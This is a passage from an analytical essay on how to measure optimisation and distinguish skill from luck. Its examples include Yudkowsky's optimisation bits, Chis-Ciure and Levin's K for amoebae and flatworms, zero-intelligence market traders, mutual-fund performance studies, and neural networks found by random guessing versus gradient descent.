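The observer also has to know the objective. Any sequence of thirty coin tosses scores 30 bits if somebody wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky therefore asks whether stating the supposed objective shortens the whole description of what happened. Naming the sequence takes 30 bits, so the claim that somebody wanted it saves nothing. Saying that a two-headed coin wants to land heads doesn't help either, because "it always lands heads" is simpler. This rule serves roughly the same purpose as Dembski's requirement that the archer not paint the target around the arrow.

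### What blind search scores

If the ranking is continuous, so that no two outcomes tie, a single random draw has a probability of 1/2 of scoring more than 1 bit, 1/4 of scoring more than 2, and in general 2^(−*b*) of scoring more than *b*. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one day has the same probability of lasting more than *b* days, and its average lifetime is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 days. So one random draw scores about 1.44 bits on average.

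The best of *n* draws corresponds to the last of *n* atoms to decay. With *n* atoms, the first decay comes after 1/(*n* ln 2) days on average, because any of them may be the one to go. The next takes another 1/((*n* − 1) ln 2) days, and so on down to the last atom, which takes 1/ln 2 more. Adding these up gives

average score of the best of *n* draws = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) / ln 2 = *H*ₙ / ln 2 bits,

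where *H*ₙ is the sum in brackets. This comes to 4.2 bits for ten draws, 10.8 for a thousand, 20.8 for a million and 40.7 for a trillion. For large *n* it is close to log₂ *n* + 0.83, so each doubling of the number of draws adds about one bit.

Guess and check can therefore reach any score if it runs long enough. A 20-bit outcome may come from a skilled designer or from a million blind draws with the failures discarded. The monkey and Dawkins's program both produce the same line of *Hamlet*, so both score 133 bits, although the monkey needs vastly more attempts.

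The score also depends on how many worse outcomes there could have been. Suppose a program has to print the smallest whole number it can, and prints zero. On a printer limited to ten digits, zero is the best of 10^10 possible outputs and scores 33 bits. On a printer with room for twenty digits, it scores 66 bits, although the program has done nothing more.

The bits also don't measure how hard a problem is for anyone who does better than guess. A comment on *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 post by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, compares subtraction with the problem of finding values that make a complicated logical formula true. No known method solves every such formula quickly. Yet if a random guess were equally likely to solve a particular subtraction and a particular formula, the two solutions would score the same.

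Yudkowsky had already suggested dividing the score by the resources used, which is part of the answer. He calls intelligence "efficient optimization", and considers evolution stupid by human standards because it takes so much more time and material than an engineer. Readers had noticed that without this correction, the best searcher is one that tries everything. In the 2012 discussion, one side replied that a deadline solves the problem, since a machine that will be smashed in a year gets no credit for a search it cannot finish. The other side objected that ten minutes of exhaustive search and ten years of it would then get different scores. Both are right if the score belongs to a particular machine with a particular deadline, but then little can be learned from it about the method.

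### Dividing by the cost

Robert Chis-Ciure and Michael Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, build the cost of search into their measure from the start. Chis-Ciure studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, and Levin is a biologist at Tufts University who argues that cells and tissues solve problems much as animals do. They define intelligence in terms of

*K* = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent),

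where τ_agent is the average cost for the organism to reach its goal and τ_blind is the average cost for a random walk. The cost may be time, energy or anything else that both searches use up. A *K* of zero means that the organism does no better than chance, and each additional unit means that it searches ten times as cheaply.

Before calculating *K*, a researcher has to describe the problem. Chis-Ciure and Levin list five things to specify: the possible states, the moves between them, the physically impossible moves, the way of scoring states, and the number of steps the organism looks ahead. The researcher must then give the random walk the same problem and the same moves. Chis-Ciure and Levin warn that *K* is "only as good as the null model", or baseline.

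*K* improves on a score in bits because guess and check gets a *K* of about zero however long it runs. A high *K* therefore distinguishes guidance from a large number of independent trials, but it does not distinguish foresight from cumulative selection. Dawkins's program, which works by cumulative selection, has a *K* of about 36 measured against the monkey if it makes 100 copies per generation.

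Chis-Ciure and Levin also say that *K* adds up across the stages of a complex search. This holds only if the gains in efficiency multiply, as they do when several things must all be right at once. An amoeba that makes the same journey twice doubles both its own work and the work a random search would need, so its *K* does not change.

### The amoeba

The soil amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* crawls towards higher concentrations of the chemical cyclic AMP. Chis-Ciure and Levin consider a cell that has to travel 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length. They estimate the time for a random walk as *L*²/*D*, where *L* is the distance and *D* measures how quickly an unguided cell strays from its starting point. Measured values of *D* are 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute, which gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They say a cell following the chemical takes about 100 seconds. Using the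 middle value of 17,500 seconds, the random walk takes 175 times as long, so *K* is log₁₀ 175, or about 2.2.

They also try a different formula for the random walk, *L*²/(2*D*), which halves the blind time and lowers *K* by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3. They conclude that the order of magnitude is fairly secure.

Other assumptions matter more. By the paper's own figures, the amoeba pushes out a projection about 3 micrometres long roughly every 15 seconds. If each projection moved the whole cell forward by those 3 micrometres, the journey would take about 500 seconds, and *K* would be only 1.5.

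The blind time could also be much longer. *L*²/*D* is roughly how long an unguided cell takes to get 100 micrometres from its starting point in any direction, but a cell looking for food has to find a particular place. Suppose the food is a patch 20 micrometres wide at the centre of a round dish 2 millimetres wide. An unguided cell that starts 100 micrometres from the centre takes about 2 million seconds (23 days) to find it on average, which raises *K* to 4.3. The guided amoeba's crawl is equally short in a larger dish, so *K* rises to 6.3 if the dish is ten times as wide. On an unlimited flat surface, the average blind time is infinite, and so is *K*.

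All these values show that the amoeba follows the chemical, which nobody disputes. But they make it much harder to rank the amoeba against other organisms, and such ranking was a large part of the reason for inventing *K*. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that choosing the random walk is a matter of judgement, and they count it as a virtue of *K* that people who use it must state their choices. This is a fair defence, because a reader can check and change each number above, which is impossible with an unsupported claim that cells are clever.

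### The flatworm

Their other example, with a *K* of about 21, is the planarian, a flatworm that can regrow its head. Chis-Ciure and Levin describe an experiment that Emmons-Bell and colleagues published in 2019, in which barium chloride destroyed the heads of about 83% of the worms within three days. New tissue appeared after about 15 days although the barium was still there, and by day 37 the worms had normal-looking heads that tolerated it. The change was not genetic. Worms that spent 30 days in fresh water lost their tolerance, and a second dose of barium destroyed their heads within a day.

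The new heads differed from ordinary ones in the activity of about 2,700 genes, or 2% of the 138,026 gene sequences examined. Several of these genes affect the channels that carry charged particles into and out of cells. Blocking one kind of channel that had become active removed the tolerance.

Chis-Ciure and Levin then suppose that tolerance requires a change in just ten of the 2,700 genes. There are about 5.6 × 10^27 ways to choose ten. A headless worm has about 100,000 stem cells, each dividing about once every 30 hours. If every cell tried a new combination at each division, trying all of them would take about 6 × 10^27 seconds. The worm took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10^6 seconds, so the ratio is about 2 × 10^21. (One sentence in the paper calls the saving "ten-billion-fold", which does not match this calculation.)

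They describe their baseline as very conservative, and in some respects it is. If the random searcher had to choose from all 138,026 sequences, *K* would rise by 17. If each of the ten genes also had to change in the right direction, up or down, it would rise by another 3. But the number ten is assumed rather than measured, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Genes that must change | Possible combinations | Time for blind search | *K* |
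|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 million | 46 days | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3.3 billion | 112 years | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 41 million years | 8.6 |
| 10 | 5.6 × 10^27 | 1.9 × 10^20 years | 21.3 |
| 20 | 1.6 × 10^50 | 5.6 × 10^42 years | 43.7 |

If two genes were enough, the worm would barely beat chance. One of the genes seems to be necessary, since blocking its channel removes the tolerance, but nobody has shown that nine others are necessary too.

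The calculation also assumes that only one combination works, which is probably wrong because cells often have several ways to do the same job. If a billion combinations of ten genes would work, *K* falls by 9, to about 12. A billion would still be fewer than one in 10^18 of the possible combinations.

Letting the random searcher change only ten genes at a time is also a problem, because the worms changed about 2,700. Suppose a blind trial changes a random 2% of all the sequences, any extra changes do no harm, and the direction of change doesn't matter. Each trial then changes all ten necessary genes with a probability of about 1 in 10^17, and *K* is about 10.6. This baseline is crude too, but it comes closer to the rule that both searches should have the same moves available.

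The most important assumption is that nine right changes out of ten give no protection, which makes the worm's task the same as the monkey's. Suppose instead that each right change gives a cell some protection. With 100,000 cells and 2,700 genes, random changes to one gene per cell would try every gene dozens of times in one round. If the descendants of the best-protected cell then replaced all the other stem cells, which takes about 17 divisions, the next round could start from there. Ten rounds would take about seven months. The worm takes 37 days, which is about six times as fast, not 10^21 times. Nobody has shown that the genes work in this way, but until somebody finds out whether partial solutions help, a *K* of 21 is no evidence that the worm does much better than blind variation and selection among its own cells.

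### Whose search was it?

The calculations compare the worm with a random searcher that starts with no knowledge, although natural selection has shaped the worm's cells for hundreds of millions of years. Chis-Ciure and Levin stress that worms do not typically encounter barium in nature. A ready-made response to barium in particular is therefore unlikely. But the worm's ancestors had to keep the electrical state of their cells within limits when salt levels or temperatures changed, and the same controls may help against barium. If so, the worm had much less searching to do than the calculation suggests.

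Yudkowsky discusses a similar question about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers only had to write it once, and from their perspective all its good moves together are no more impressive than writing the program. But the program still had to search for moves in every game. Likewise, evolution produced the worm's ability to regenerate, but each poisoned worm still had to regrow its own head. Both descriptions are accurate, but they differ in whether they count the work of producing an ability or the work of using it each time.

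Adding 500 million years of ancestry to the 37 days lowers the worm's *K* from 21 to about 11.6, if the rest of Chis-Ciure and Levin's calculation is unchanged. Even this figure is too high, because evolution tried out vast numbers of worms at once and the calculation counts only the years. But the same history also produced the worm's gut and muscles, and there is no obvious way to decide how much of it to count towards the worm's response to barium.

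People depend on earlier searches too. One of Yudkowsky's readers said he might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but only a litter on a desert island. Yudkowsky replied that this is why he speaks of optimisation processes as well as optimisers, since producing a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science. His reply is sensible, but it gives up on attributing the score to the individual, and anyone asking about the worm's intelligence wants to know what score belongs to the worm itself.

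A ready-made response would be a much less plausible explanation if further experiments showed that worms could overcome many unrelated poisons their ancestors could not have met. Researchers would also have to report the poisons that the worms failed to overcome.

*K* doesn't measure foresight either. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate that the amoeba looks about one step ahead and the worm about 22,000, but they derive these figures from physical delays. The amoeba's comes from the third of a second that cyclic AMP takes to diffuse across the cell, and the worm's is the number of seconds in a six-hour phase of its stem cells' division. A process can be slow without involving any prediction, as when a loaf takes an hour to cool.

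Chis-Ciure and Levin describe another experiment, which intervened in the worm's mechanism instead of timing the worm and gives much better evidence that something in it represents a future result. Researchers used a drug to alter the pattern of voltages across the bodies of one-headed worms. The worms still looked normal, and the usual head-marker genes were active only at the head end. But when the researchers cut them, the pieces grew two heads, and did so again after later cuts. Chis-Ciure and Levin interpret the voltage pattern as a stored representation of the body the worm will build if injured. A sceptic could call it merely a cause of the second head, but the pattern does exist before the injury and differs from the worm's present shape.

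### Water running downhill

A long-standing objection to measures of this kind is that water running downhill would score well. By the *L*²/*D* formula, a molecule in still water takes about 14 years to drift one metre, but a trickle may carry it that far downhill in ten seconds. If the goal is to get downhill, the trickle's *K* is 7.6, more than five orders of magnitude better than the amoeba's.

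The random walk should arguably include gravity, since *K* requires both searches to obey the same physical constraints, and the trickle's *K* would then be zero. But the chemical reactions that steer the amoeba are physical too, and including them would make its *K* zero as well. A fair baseline has to leave out whatever does the optimising and keep everything else, so the person constructing it must already know where the optimiser is. The optimiser is easy to locate in a chess program that chooses moves, but much harder in natural selection, which has no obvious boundary.

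Chis-Ciure and Levin could also say that the amoeba has goals of its own and water does not. They require the scoring of states to reflect what matters to the system, such as its survival. This excludes the trickle, but only because the researcher decided beforehand which things have goals, and a high *K* then cannot be evidence of having one. They also follow the psychologist William James in defining intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means, but their formula has no term for obstacles. (Recovery from disturbance is the main criterion in *The ground of optimization*, a 2020 essay by Alex Flint, although a ball rolling into a valley meets it too.)

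Yudkowsky would exclude water on different grounds. He thinks something is worth calling an optimiser only if there is no simpler description, and "water flows downhill" is simple enough. Yet he does not think a known, predictable method rules out optimisation. Replying to a reader, he mentioned a program that had recently begun to play provably perfect draughts, and treated it as absurd to conclude that playing draughts requires no optimisation. A reader commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of proposed measures, objected that on Yudkowsky's approach nothing would be an optimiser to somebody who knew everything. Another reader answered that the score measures how surprising the result would be if there were no optimiser, which stays the same after someone learns how the optimiser works. That seems right about the score, but choosing the baseline is still as difficult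 as before.

Some people accept that water is an optimiser, though a weak one that stops at the first hollow it reaches. This is consistent with the broad definition, which already includes Sober's toy for sorting balls. It is awkward only for those who want the same number to measure intelligence also.

### Later measures

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also considers a different defect in Yudkowsky's bits, which depend only on the ranking of outcomes and not on how much better one is than another. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and are worth 0, 3 and 4. Someone who secures the middle one for certain scores −log₂(2/3), or 0.58 bits. Someone who takes an even gamble between the worst and the best scores 0 or 1.58 bits, which averages 0.79. The gamble gets the higher average score, although it is worth 2 on average and the certain outcome is worth 3.

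One proposed repair uses the values themselves, measured upwards from the worst possible outcome. It fails because adding an imaginary catastrophe to the list of outcomes, even with a probability of zero, can push the score arbitrarily close to zero. Another, from the researcher John Wentworth, converts values into probabilities and measures the result in bits. But doubling all the values doubles the number of bits, even though the units of value are arbitrary.

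These failures are not just bad luck. Suppose a measure compares what happens by default with what happens after an action, and has to satisfy six conditions:

- small changes in the probabilities or values never make the score jump
- multiplying all the values by the same positive number makes no difference
- adding the same number to all the values makes no difference
- an action that leaves the average value unchanged scores zero
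- an action with a higher average value scores higher
- choosing between two actions at random scores the average of their scores, weighted by the probability of choosing each

Each of the six conditions looks reasonable, but any measure that meets them all is just the gain in average value, expressed in some chosen unit. The last condition requires the score to be an average of numbers attached to individual outcomes. The one before it requires these numbers to rank every gamble exactly as the original values do. By a standard theorem in decision theory, only the original values, rescaled and shifted, can do this.

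Since no measure can satisfy all six conditions, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the last. In his version, the score of a beneficial action is the smallest change to the default probabilities that would have raised the average value by at least as much. An agent that changes the world drastically for a small gain gets credit only for the small change that would have been enough. This measure satisfies the other five conditions, but someone still has to supply the default probabilities. One reader of the 2023 review argued that working these out is essentially the whole problem, because they already specify how hard each outcome is to reach.

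*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) takes a more recent approach, scoring behaviour instead of results. It starts with a causal model, which specifies how each variable affects the others. It then measures how well one variable, such as an agent's choice of action, can be predicted from the hypothesis that it is optimising a particular set of values. If the values are unknown, a researcher can test a whole family of them. A lucky success need not score highly, because the score depends on how the choice varies with the circumstances. But a stream that always takes the lower of two channels should still score well, since the hypothesis that it is trying to lose height predicts its course perfectly.

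## Random traders and lucky fund managers

Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that a century of profits does not prove that a firm's owners knew what they were doing. When the future is uncertain, he wrote, firms cannot choose whatever brings the highest profit, as economists usually assumed they did, because each choice could lead to a range of profits and the ranges overlap. But he thought economists could keep many of their predictions, because markets remove firms that lose money, whatever the reasons for their decisions.

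He imagines thousands of travellers who each pick a road out of Chicago at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon the only cars still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might credit their drivers with foresight. If somebody moves the petrol to another road, the drivers stranded there can set off again, and the traffic changes although no driver has changed course. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict the traffic without knowing the drivers' reasons.

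The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer tells a researcher that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive. The average firm will therefore come to use less labour, even if no employer adjusted his workforce.

Alchian also borrows an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses his lead. Alchian says about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand years if the players left the game to their heirs. A direct calculation gives roughly 80 and 8. A firm's survival for a hundred years is therefore little evidence of skill unless we know how many firms started and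 what risks they took.

### Acting as if

Levallois (2008) writes in *One Analogy Can Hide Another* that some historians see Alchian's article as a late contribution to a dispute that began in 1939. That year, Robert Hall and Charles Hitch reported that businessmen set prices by a rule of thumb based on their full costs, not by the method in economics textbooks.

Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of the textbooks in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. He compared a firm to an expert billiard player. An observer can predict the player's shots by supposing that he solves equations for the paths of the balls, even though he doesn't. Friedman thought economists should likewise judge an assumption by its predictions, not by whether it describes how anyone thinks. He argued that firms would be unlikely to stay in business for long unless they behaved roughly as if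 they were maximising profit.

This goes further than Alchian did. In his account a firm survives by making a profit, and for that it only has to do better than its actual competitors. He remarks that the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. Suppose a town could support a bakery that earns £100,000 a year, but of the three bakeries that have opened, one earns £30,000, one earns £10,000 and one loses money. Selection will remove the third and perhaps the second, but it cannot produce the £100,000 bakery, because nobody has tried it. Econlib, an online economics library, summarises Alchian as saying that surviving firms came close to maximising profits "by luck or by design". Alchian is more cautious in his article, where he warns economists against assuming that firms will converge on the best possible action.

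Selection can also favour recklessness. Suppose a thousand firms each take a gamble that doubles their money one time in twenty and otherwise ruins them, while fifty prudent firms each earn a safe 10%. About fifty gamblers will succeed and be the most profitable firms of the year, but anyone who copied them would probably go bankrupt.

Edith Penrose objected to comparing firms with organisms in a 1952 article, *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm*. She argued that organisms compete because they produce more offspring than their environment can support, which requires no motive. New firms appear because people hope to make money, so a theory that leaves out motives cannot explain why firms compete. She added that firms may deliberately change their environment instead of adapting to it.

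Alchian compared imitation in the economy to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection. The analogy seems weakest for imitation, because cells copy genes without understanding them, while a firm copies a successful rival only if somebody notices the success, forms a view about its cause and wants the same result.

Penrose's objection is strong against anyone who thinks markets could work without human purposes, but Alchian did not think this. He presented the random travellers as an extreme case and added imitation and deliberate experiment later in the same article. Her criticism does not refute his point that a population of profitable firms isn't evidence that their owners foresaw what would be profitable.

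### Traders with no intelligence

Experimenters can rerun a small market with the intelligence removed, which nobody can do with a whole economy. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder compared human traders with computer programs that made random offers. They called these "zero-intelligence" traders because the programs did not seek profit, remember anything or learn.

People and programs traded in a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers may announce prices at any time. A buyer's offer is a bid and a seller's is an ask. When the highest bid reaches the lowest ask, those two traders trade at the price of whichever offer came first.

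The experimenters assign each buyer a value for the goods and each seller a cost. If a buyer who values a unit at $10 pays $6 to a seller whose cost is $2, each gains $4. A different price would divide the $8 differently but not change the total. The market's efficiency is the traders' total gain as a percentage of the largest total possible.

Gode and Sunder used two kinds of random trader. The unconstrained programs picked any price within a fixed range, so they often traded at a loss. The constrained programs also picked prices at random, but buyers never bid more than their value and sellers never asked for less than their cost. Over five markets, people achieved about 98% of the possible gain on average. The unconstrained programs averaged about 78% and achieved less than half in one market. Banning losses was enough to bring random traders up to the human level, with the constrained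 programs averaging about 99%.

A market with four traders shows how this can happen. Ann values a unit at $10 and Ben values one at $4. Carl can supply a unit for $2 and Dora can supply one for $8. The best outcome is for Ann to buy from Carl, which produces a gain of $8, and for Ben and Dora not to trade. If everyone trades, the total gain is only $4, because the buyers' values add up to $14 and the sellers' costs to $10. Unconstrained programs that keep making offers will all trade eventually, so they get half of the possible gain, an efficiency of 50%.

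Now suppose nobody may trade at a loss. In each round, all four announce random prices between $0 and $10 within that limit, and the highest bidder buys from the lowest asker if the bid is high enough. Ben can never bid more than $4, so Ann usually outbids him. Dora can never ask for less than $8, so Carl usually undercuts her. Ann and Carl make the first deal about 91% of the time, and Ben and Dora then cannot trade. In the other 9%, the wrong pair trades first, the remaining two trade later, and the total is $4. Average efficiency is about 96%, although every price is random.

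Most of the optimisation here comes from the rules. The ban blocks the worst deals, and the auction gives priority to the highest bid and the lowest ask, which tend to come from the traders with the most to gain. In *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient*, Gode and Sunder (1997) likewise attribute high efficiency to a market's observable rules, as long as traders follow them.

Critics have objected that the ban on losses is not a rule of the market. Ordinary markets let a buyer pay more than an item is worth to her, and an auctioneer doesn't know that value. This objection seems right. A trader who refuses to lose money is already responding to her own interests, so the constrained programs have a little of the intelligence that Gode and Sunder meant to remove. But that very small amount was enough for the programs to match people on this measure.

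The programs also had many chances to trade, because they could keep drawing new prices. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* examines the same kind of market without these repeated draws. Avoiding losses is no longer enough to make the market efficient, although the continuous double auction still does better than other procedures in which traders act one after another. Learning greatly improves efficiency in this version but slightly reduces it when traders can draw again, which suggests that repeated guessing had partly substituted for judgement.

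### Where random traders miss the price

Prices distinguish random traders from people better than efficiency does. The equilibrium price is the one at which buyers want to buy as many units as sellers want to sell, and prices in human experiments usually approach it. Gode and Sunder reported that the constrained programs' prices also moved towards it by the end of each trading period. This can happen without learning because buyers with high values and sellers with low costs tend to trade first, and the remaining traders can agree only on a narrower range of prices.

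In 1997 Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that the average price among random traders can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are not mirror images of each other. They could also predict the size of the gap from probability theory.

For example, suppose ten sellers each have a cost of $2 and five buyers each value a unit at $10. Five sellers will find no buyer, so sellers who want to trade should undercut one another until the price is close to $2. Random sellers, however, ask for anything from $2 to $10, and random buyers bid anything up to $10. When a single random bid and a single random ask allow a trade, the average price is $6, assuming that either offer is equally likely to have come first. The extra sellers bring this down somewhat, because the lowest ask gets the deal, but random sellers never learn to ask for $2. Efficiency is still 100%, since any five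 deals produce the full gain of $40.

Cliff later designed "zero-intelligence plus" traders, which adjust their profit margins in response to other traders' offers and deals. *ZIP60* cites experiments in which these programs outperformed people in markets that contained both. Sunder (2022) accepts in *Importance of Being Intelligent* that some market outcomes depend on traders' intelligence, while others are much the same without it. To tell whether traders are intelligent, an observer therefore has to choose an outcome that intelligence affects.

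### Simulating funds without skill

Investment funds are a harder case, because luck has a large effect on returns. A mutual fund pools the money of many savers, and an active manager picks shares to try to beat the market. With thousands of funds, some will have excellent records by luck. Ryle's marksman could show whether his hit was luck by firing again, but a fund manager needs years to produce a few more results.

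Fund companies can also create good records by selection. They commonly start new funds with their own money and open them to the public only if the returns are good. If a company starts 16 funds whose managers have no skill, and each fund has an even chance of beating the market in any year, on average one will beat it in each of its first four years.

In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Fama and French (2010) reduced this problem by ignoring each fund's results until it held $5 million. They studied 3,156 active funds that invested mainly in American shares between January 1984 and September 2006. For each fund they estimated *alpha*, its average return above that of a comparable mix of passive investments. They then calculated a *t*-statistic by dividing alpha by its standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to have moved the estimate. A fund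 with a small advantage can have a higher *t*-statistic than one with a larger advantage if its returns are steadier.

To find out what luck alone would produce, they subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns. This made its average advantage zero but preserved its good and bad months. They then drew 273 months at random from the 273 in the period, allowing repeats, and recalculated every fund's *t*-statistic, repeating the process 10,000 times. Each run used the same months for all the funds, because funds often do well or badly together.

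The table compares the *t*-statistics of the simulated funds with those of the real ones. A fund at the 90th percentile did better than 90% of the others.

| Percentile | Simulated average | Real funds, after fees | Real funds, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| 10th | −1.32 | −2.34 | −1.72 |
| 50th | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
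| 99th | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

An alpha of zero after fees means a manager has just enough skill to cover costs. Most real funds did worse. Funds around the 90th percentile beat their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year, but about 92% of the simulations had a better 90th percentile. About 30% of the funds had a positive alpha after fees, and Fama and French conclude that most of those were just lucky.

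Only the top 3% or so of managers did about as well as they would have if every manager could cover costs. Even this result weakens when the benchmark includes momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising. A manager who mechanically buys recent winners can look skilled if the benchmark leaves momentum out.

Before fees, the real results were more spread out than the simulated ones. The real 95th percentile was higher than the simulated one in 92% of the simulations, and the real 5th percentile was lower in about 96%. This suggests that some managers add to returns and others reduce them. Fama and French estimate that about one fund in six has a true alpha above 1.25% a year before fees, and about one in forty has one above 2.5%.

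But they could not reliably tell which funds these were. The average standard error of a single fund's alpha was 3.4% a year, and the average fund had about nine years of results. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the length of the record, so a fund with a true alpha of 2.5% would need roughly 70 years of results before its alpha was likely to be twice its standard error.

### How many managers are skilled?

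In 2006 Kosowski and colleagues used similar simulations and found that a substantial share of funds outperformed. They simulated each fund separately and usually required at least 60 months of results, while Fama and French required only eight. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested both methods on artificial data in which they had chosen which funds were skilled.

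Harvey and Liu found that the method used by Kosowski and colleagues detects skill too easily. When no fund had any skill, a test that should have given a false positive 5% of the time gave one between 8.5% and 23.2% of the time, depending on the part of the distribution examined.

Fama and French's method had the opposite problem. A fund with 23 months of results might appear in only 11 of the months drawn for a simulation, and such small samples often produce extreme *t*-statistics by chance. This makes the simulated funds look luckier than they should, so skilled funds no longer stand out. When Harvey and Liu gave 5% of the funds substantial skill, the method detected skill among the funds in at most 15% of trials, even with a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%. Using only funds with five years of results raised this to about 22%.

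In those trials, the highest alpha among the unskilled funds was on average larger than the highest among the skilled ones, because there were 19 times as many unskilled funds and so many more chances for one to get an extreme result by luck. Harvey and Liu corrected the method and applied it to real funds. They place the evidence for outperformance between the findings of the two earlier studies.

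This makes it less certain that hardly any managers can cover their costs, but it doesn't change the result for the average investor. Fama and French also found, without relying on the simulations, that active funds as a whole earned roughly 0.8 to 1% a year less after fees than comparable passive investments. *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance* (2016) applies both original methods to funds investing in British shares. Under either method, the average manager fails to beat the benchmark after fees. Before fees, 95% of managers do no better than luck under one method, and none do under the other.

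*Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2015) is more favourable to managers because it measures skill by the money a fund extracts from the market. An advantage of 1% on a billion dollars is worth $10 million a year, while 5% on $10 million is worth $500,000. By this measure the average fund extracted about $3.2 million a year, and differences between funds lasted as long as ten years, which is hard to attribute to luck. For a fund of $648 million, the average size in Fama and French's sample, $3.2 million is about 0.5% a year. Fama and French estimated an advantage of 0.13% before fees on the total money in active funds, with a standard error of about 0.3%, so the two results are not clearly inconsistent.

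A manager can have this kind of skill even if her investors gain nothing from it, because her fees may be as large as the advantage. She can also be highly intelligent and have no advantage. Before costs, some investors can beat the market only if others fall short of it, and many of those others are also well-informed professionals. If every active investor became twice as good at valuing companies, their average alpha before costs would still be zero.

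## Neural networks found by guessing and by gradient descent

With artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, researchers can test whether a search method affects the quality of what it finds. They can't do this with a fund manager, who can't relive the same years picking shares by lot. With networks, they can keep the program and the data the same and change only how they search for a good version of the program. Gradient descent improves a program in small steps that reduce its error, while guess and check draws versions at random until one meets a set standard. If both methods produce equally good networks, the guidance in gradient descent affects only how much computation the search takes.

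### One step of gradient descent

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is a search for weights that give the right answers on a set of examples. The training error measures how far the network's answers on those examples are from the right ones, and the test error measures the same thing on examples not used in training. A network generalises if its test error is low too.

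Real networks have thousands or billions of weights, but two are enough to show the procedure. Suppose a program has to learn a bakery's prices. Its weights are its estimates of the prices of a loaf and a bun, and its only training example is an order of one of each, which cost £2. Both weights start at zero, so it predicts a bill of £0. If the error is the square of the difference between the predicted and actual bills in pounds, it starts at 4.

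Gradient descent calculates the slope of the error for each weight, which is how fast the error would change if that weight rose slightly. It then changes every weight at once by the rule

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope,

where the learning rate is a small number that sets the length of the step. Here the slope is 2 × (0 − 2) = −4 for both weights. With a learning rate of 0.1, each price rises by 40p, the predicted bill becomes 80p and the error falls to 1.44. The next step adds 24p to each price, and after ten steps the predicted bill is about a penny short of £2. Large networks usually calculate each step from a small random batch of examples, a variant known as stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

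The program ends up with a price of £1 for each item, but any pair of prices that adds up to £2 would fit the order equally well, such as £1.80 for the loaf and 20p for the bun. Gradient descent arrives at equal prices because it starts both weights at zero and always changes them by the same amount.

If the true prices are £1 each, the program predicts the price of a single loaf perfectly. If guess and check draws both prices uniformly at random between £0 and £2 until they add up to almost exactly £2, its price for a loaf is 50p out on average. But if a loaf costs £1.80, gradient descent is 80p out and guess and check is 82p out on average. The tendency towards equal prices is an advantage only when the true prices are similar.

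### The volume hypothesis

Like the bakery program, modern networks have many more weights than they need to fit their training data. A vast number of weight settings fit the examples, and some do badly on other data. Gradient descent nevertheless tends to find settings that generalise. Researchers usually explain this by a bias in the method, similar to its tendency towards equal prices in the bakery.

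Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, proposed a different explanation, the volume hypothesis. If each weight is a dimension, the weight settings that fit the training data occupy a region of a very high-dimensional space. The hypothesis is that settings that generalise well fill most of that region. A setting picked from it at random would then probably generalise, and gradient descent would not need a bias of its own towards such settings.

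They tested this with a version of LeNet, a small image-recognition network, that had more than 10,000 weights. The task was to tell two kinds of image apart, such as two handwritten digits, after training on between 2 and 32 examples. For guess and check, they drew every weight uniformly at random between −1 and 1, and kept a network only if it classified all the training images correctly. The network can fit the training images perfectly and still misclassify 10,000 test images, according to the slides for a talk by Chiang and colleagues. But the guessed networks generalised about as well as those trained with SGD.

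Chiang and colleagues got this result by comparing networks only with others of similar loss, a finer measure of training error that also depends on how confidently a network gives the right answer. Without this grouping, according to the slides, SGD would do "much much better", because most guessed networks have higher losses. The grouping is a sensible way to test whether SGD contributes anything beyond a low loss, but it is misleading as a test of whether guessing could replace SGD, because guessing rarely produces the low-loss networks that SGD usually finds.

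In larger tests, with ten kinds of image and 100 to 1,000 training examples, Chiang and colleagues replaced guess and check with pattern search, which changes one weight at a time, and a greedy search, which tries random changes to the best network so far. Both methods generalised about as well as SGD. But both build on earlier successes, so they are forms of cumulative selection, and according to the slides these tests do not directly support the volume hypothesis. The tests suggest that a search can work without gradients, but they don't show that it can work without any guidance.

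### An unfair start

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) argued that the original experiments had put SGD at a disadvantage. They produced 2,000 LeNet networks by each method, using the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the earlier work, its networks classified 83.6% of the test images correctly, compared with 82.8% for the guessed networks. When it started from the smaller weights that practitioners normally use, its accuracy rose to 96.3%.

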